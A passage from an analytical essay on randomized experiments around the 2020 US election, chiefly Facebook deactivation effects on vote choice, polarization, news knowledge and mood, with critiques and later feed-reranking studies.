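The main reason for doubt is that opinions of Trump barely moved. In the Control group, people who rated Trump one SD more favorably scored 0.6 points higher on the vote scale. Leaving Facebook lowered favorability by 0.013 SD, which would correspond to a fall of about 0.008 in the vote score (0.013 × 0.6), less than a third of the estimated effect. Even the largest fall in favorability within the confidence interval, 0.030 SD, would correspond to a fall of only 0.018.

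A smaller effect would reconcile these results. A fall of 0.008 in the vote score is within the confidence interval and would mean that about 0.4% of participants switched. The data are therefore compatible with Facebook helping Trump slightly, but they are weak evidence that it did and provide little guidance on how much.

If Facebook did help Trump, the experiment cannot show how. Allcott and colleagues suggest that his campaign may have used the platform more effectively than Biden's, or that posts from users, pages and groups may have favored him overall.

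### How the results compare with 2018

The table compares the effects of leaving Facebook in the two studies. The 2018 intervals are approximate.

| Outcome | 2018 midterms | 2020 presidential election |
|---|---|---|
| News knowledge questions | −0.12 SD (−0.22 to −0.02) | −0.098 SD (P < 0.01) |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 SD (−0.14 to 0.02) | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to 0.000) |
| Issue polarization | −0.10 SD (−0.18 to −0.02) | Within ±0.04 SD |
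| Turnout, self-reported | −3 points (−7 to 1) | Within about ±1.6 points |
| Turnout, voting records | +3 points (−3 to 9) | Close to zero |

Allcott and colleagues say the two studies found similar effects on news knowledge, but do not give the 2018 figure. The comparable 2018 result is the 0.12 SD fall in how well people judged recent news stories, not the 0.19 SD fall in the broader index. The larger 2020 study closely reproduced the 0.12 SD result.

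The results for affective polarization are also compatible. The 2020 confidence interval only just includes the 2018 estimate of −0.06 SD. Both studies estimated a small reduction, but neither established that there was one. The measures differed somewhat because the 2018 estimate used only ratings of the parties themselves.

The studies disagree on issue polarization. The 2020 interval excludes the 2018 estimate of −0.10 SD. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the 2018 interval extends to about −0.02 SD and a very small reduction might fit both studies. But the 2020 experiment, which was larger, gives no reason to expect an effect as big as the 2018 estimate.

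One of two possible explanations Allcott and colleagues offer is that people see so much political information during a presidential race, wherever they get their news, that leaving Facebook removes little that would affect their opinions. Gentzkow told SIEPR that the platforms might still widen political divides where people's views are less entrenched. The explanation is plausible, but people off Facebook lost about as much news knowledge in 2020 as in 2018. Other coverage did not replace all the news they missed, so the explanation works only if that coverage replaced the kind of news that shapes opinions on policy.

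The other explanation is that the two surveys covered different issues. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues asked about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court and the Mueller investigation. The 2020 survey replaced these with subjects such as masks and unemployment benefits. But both surveys included a question on whether the police treat Black and white people equally fairly, one of the two issues on which leaving Facebook reduced polarization most in 2018.

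## Objections and later experiments, 2024 to 2026

When the deactivation paper came out in May 2024, Meta said the findings agreed with the project's earlier papers in showing "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". That description roughly fits the estimates for polarization and turnout, but it leaves out political participation, the one primary outcome that changed significantly on both platforms.

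In *The Politics of Social Media Research* (2024), Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, and Paul Barrett, formerly of New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, disputed the company's interpretation of the results. They argued that comparing two groups whose time off Facebook differed by five weeks could not rule out the influence of years of use. By the autumn of 2020, many participants may already have formed the beliefs that would guide their votes.

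Gentzkow largely agreed, telling NBC News that the study could not show whether social media had caused polarization over a decade. He told Hendrix and Barrett that "we can't roll back the clock" to see a world in which Facebook had never existed. The study found little change when people left for a few weeks, but that does not show that 20 years of Facebook had little effect on politicians, parties and the news media.

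### Why five weeks may be too short

An effect might take longer than five weeks to appear, or it might already have happened and persist after people leave. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes both points about teenagers' mental health. Most experiments measure what happens when people quit after years of use, while the public argument is mainly about what happened when they joined. A teenager who has learned from social media to compare herself with others may keep doing so after she quits.

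This applies to politics too. Someone who came to despise the other party through Facebook in 2014 is unlikely to stop despising it after five weeks away in 2020. An experiment could therefore find that quitting has no effect even if joining had a large one.

Extrapolating the 2020 estimate over a longer period is also risky. If the estimated 0.031 SD reduction in affective polarization from leaving Facebook kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 0.32 SD in a year (0.031 × 52 ÷ 5). That equals about 15 years of the average growth in American polarization since 1978, which is hard to believe for a single app. Any real effect probably levels off, or even fades as people get used to life without Facebook, but the experiment was too short to show when.

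Hendrix and Barrett put more weight on Facebook's internal documents, many of them leaked by former employee Frances Haugen. According to press reports on those documents, executives declined to adopt some measures that company researchers had identified to reduce polarization and incitement. An internal team also concluded that Facebook had failed to stop the "Stop the Steal" movement from using the platform to subvert the election.

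These documents are strong evidence about how the company behaved and how a movement organized, but weaker evidence about whether Facebook changed ordinary users' opinions, which the experiment measured. The experiment's comparison also ended before that movement began to grow rapidly, so the results don't contradict the internal findings.

### Nyhan's reading of the project

Nyhan made his best-documented remarks about the project in 2023, before the deactivation paper came out, and they concerned a different experiment. He was one of four lead authors of *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which reported that experiment in *Nature* that July. For about three months, the team showed some 20,000 consenting users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leanings. This had no measurable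 effect on the users' political attitudes. Nyhan said at the time that the findings did not remove all reason for concern about social media.

Nyhan went further in *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, a Reimagining the Internet interview with the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman recorded around September 2023. Zuckerman asked whether the result meant that social media was hard to fix or that it had less influence on people's politics than many assume. Nyhan chose the second explanation. He pointed out that even campaign advertisements, which are designed to persuade, have very small effects in the most rigorous studies.

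In the second part of the Reimagining the Internet interview, he said that "we're not polarized because of social media". He said American politics was usually highly partisan, except in the decades after the Second World War, when the parties were divided internally because they kept race off the national agenda. In his account, the civil rights revolution ended that, and the parties gradually sorted into two opposed camps long before Facebook existed.

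The history is good evidence that social media did not start the trend, but neither the history nor a three-month experiment can rule out that social media added to it. Nyhan's conclusion therefore depends on more than the project's results, and it is stronger than Gentzkow's comments on the deactivation study.

Nyhan also argued for studying more specific harms, such as attacks on democracy, resistance to vaccines and violence by extremists. Most users see very little of the worst content, but a small minority see a lot of it, and some may act on it. The deactivation experiment could easily miss such harm. If leaving Facebook made 1% of participants less hostile by one SD and had no effect on anyone else, average hostility would fall by only 0.01 SD, too little for even this study to detect.

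### One person leaves, everyone else stays

Comparing people who deactivated Facebook with the Control group cannot reveal any effect Facebook may have had on politics as a whole, because both groups live with the same politics. For example, a woman in Ohio who deactivates her account at the end of September might still hear from her brother what he has read on Facebook. Her local television station might still favor stories that do well there, and candidates might still write lines that their supporters will want to share.

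Economists call changes that arise only when many people act at once *general-equilibrium effects*. Felton distinguishes between a "local" intervention, in which one person quits, and a "global" one, in which everyone does. The two are related as follows:

effect if everyone leaves = effect of leaving alone + further effect of everyone else leaving too

The deactivation experiment estimates only the effect of one person leaving Facebook while everyone else stays. For example, people might average 50 on a 100-point scale of hostility to the other party while everyone uses Facebook, and someone who leaves alone might fall to 49. If the whole country left and the average fell to 42, the experiment would have captured only one point of the eight-point drop. If campaigns responded by moving their harshest attacks to television and the average rose to 51, the experiment's estimate would have the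 wrong sign.

Felton compares the problem to smoking in a badly ventilated apartment building. If one resident quits, her neighbors' smoke still harms her, so she benefits less than she would if everyone in the building quit. He uses the comparison only to explain scale and does not suggest that social media is as harmful as tobacco.

He describes four ways other people's social media use might affect a teenager who quits. Friends may show posts to her, their low mood may spread to her, and she may feel left out of a social life organized online. Institutions may also adapt to social media, for example when news outlets publish more negative stories because those are shared more widely.

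The first and last of these apply readily to politics, since people repeat political news to each other and both journalists and candidates compete for attention. Hostility may spread through conversation much as low mood does. Exclusion from a friend group matters less for opinions about the parties. These mechanisms are plausible, but Felton does not estimate how large any of them would be in an election. He argues that small effects in individual experiments are poor evidence against the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but he does not endorse that claim.

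One remedy is to randomize whole groups, such as schools, so that friends leave together. Felton cites a 2026 trial of this kind by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which found suggestive evidence that the effect per person is larger when more people take part. The result is harder to interpret because only about a third of the people around the main participants deactivated. In politics, a group trial could capture changes in conversations among friends or neighbors but would miss most changes in national news coverage and campaigning, which would require a large part of the country to leave.

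### Meta's emergency changes to the feed

Another objection is that Facebook was not operating normally in the autumn of 2020. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break the glass" measures to limit misinformation, hate speech and incitement. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues cited these measures in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), a critique of another study from the same project. In that study, led by Andrew Guess, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order from 24 September to 23 December.

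Guess and his co-authors had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the normal, algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. But the algorithm changed partway through their study. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes to the algorithm might explain a considerable part of its apparent advantage. The two figures measure different things over different periods, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Guess and his co-authors replied, and their original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

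The criticism applies less strongly to the deactivation study. The fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, the last day of the five-week comparison. Meta began demoting posts that alleged voter fraud on 5 November and boosting higher-quality news outlets on 7 November. Both groups had their accounts back by then, so these changes affected them alike.

However, some of the measures began earlier and overlapped with the deactivation period, in some cases for most of it. Meta stopped recommending newly created groups on 4 October and began slowing the spread of links from unfamiliar websites on 9 October. In the last two weeks of October, it also demoted posts that its systems flagged as possibly containing hate speech or incitement.

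Other research from the project suggests that the overlap may have mattered. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which Nyhan also co-authored, traced about a billion posts that US adults shared between July 2020 and February 2021. The spread of misinformation dropped sharply in the periods of heaviest moderation around the election. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that sharing had fallen to near zero just before the vote, and that this was unlikely to have happened by itself. He could not say which measure was responsible. The academics had asked Meta for more details about the measures but did not get them.

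The Control group may therefore have seen less misinformation on Facebook than usual, particularly toward the end of the five weeks. If so, the experiment could understate how much leaving Facebook under normal conditions reduces belief in false stories. The measures probably matter less for the polarization results, because only about 6% of the content people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, according to figures cited by Allcott and colleagues. Facebook and Instagram have since reduced political content in their feeds, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the 2020 results to later elections.

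### Mood and political advertising

The same project produced two further experimental papers that help to interpret the deactivation results. Nyhan is a co-author of both.

The mood paper used the same participants. The survey asked how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and Allcott and colleagues combined the answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, which remained significant after adjustment for all 61 primary and secondary outcomes in the plan. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not significant after the same adjustment (P = 0.016, Q = 0.14).

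Both effects are small. Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions, more than four times the Facebook effect. In exploratory analyses, the Facebook improvement came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram improvement from women under 25. People who were more engaged in politics did not benefit significantly more than others, so there is no sign that avoiding election news caused the improvement.

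Other evidence on mood is mixed. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review in *Scientific Reports* which found that giving up the platforms entirely made people feel neither better nor worse. Many earlier trials were too small to detect an improvement of 0.06 SD, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues also tested the effect of removing political ads while people kept using the platforms. Their paper, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026, covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political ads in some randomly chosen users' feeds with other ads. Control users saw an average of 23 political ads a week on Facebook and about six on Instagram.

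Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, participation, turnout or vote choice. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 SD on knowledge, participation and both kinds of polarization. The reported limit for turnout is 0.0069 "percentage points", but this is almost certainly a proportion, which would make the limit 0.69 percentage points.

The effects may have been weak partly because both parties' campaigns advertised mostly to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads people saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade.

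The deactivation experiment found uncertain evidence that Facebook helped Trump. If Facebook did help him, the ad experiment gives no reason to think that paid advertising was how. Allcott and colleagues found that about two thirds of the partisan presidential ads in Facebook users' feeds favored the Democrats, and that removing all political ads did not detectably change the Trump vote. In another group, Meta removed only ads that campaigns had used their own data to aim at particular people. The Trump vote in that group rose slightly, though not significantly after adjustment.

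### Other countries and other ways to change a feed

Later experiments outside the United States have found a similar mixture of effects. In France in 2022, Kevin Arceneaux and four co-authors found that using Facebook increased political knowledge and reduced well-being, in line with the 2018 American study. They also tried informational treatments, which did little to help.

In the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, participants in another experiment kept using WhatsApp but reduced their exposure to the multimedia content that often carries rumors there. According to *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, they remembered seeing fewer of the false rumors that circulated widely during the campaign. But they became no better at telling true claims from false ones, and neither polarization nor well-being changed significantly.

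Some researchers have instead tried to improve what people see while they stay online. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed how often partisan users of X (formerly Twitter) saw posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Doing this for about a week before the 2024 election changed affective polarization by roughly three years' worth of its long-term growth. They measured the outcome a day after the experiment, so they could not tell whether the change lasted.

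Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test during and after the same election. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The team randomly assigned them to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added articles from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

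Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point feeling thermometer, equivalent to two and a half years of the gap's average growth. News knowledge, well-being and support for partisan violence did not detectably change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

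The reduction in polarization that Stray and colleagues found is almost the same size as the 2020 estimate for leaving Facebook. They reported their result as significant at the 5% level, as the 2020 estimate was before adjustment for multiple tests. The two results are more alike than their headlines suggest, and both are compatible with a very small reduction.

The new feeds were also limited to desktop browsers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but the team found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently. Their experiment, like the deactivation studies, could not test effects at that scale.

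A larger international study may show how far the findings depend on the country. *Nature* has accepted the study's plan in principle, so the journal intends to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the team plans to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks, and to collect data through 2026. According to CSMaP, the study will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes toward other groups and well-being, and compare the effects across countries with different levels of income, inequality and democracy.
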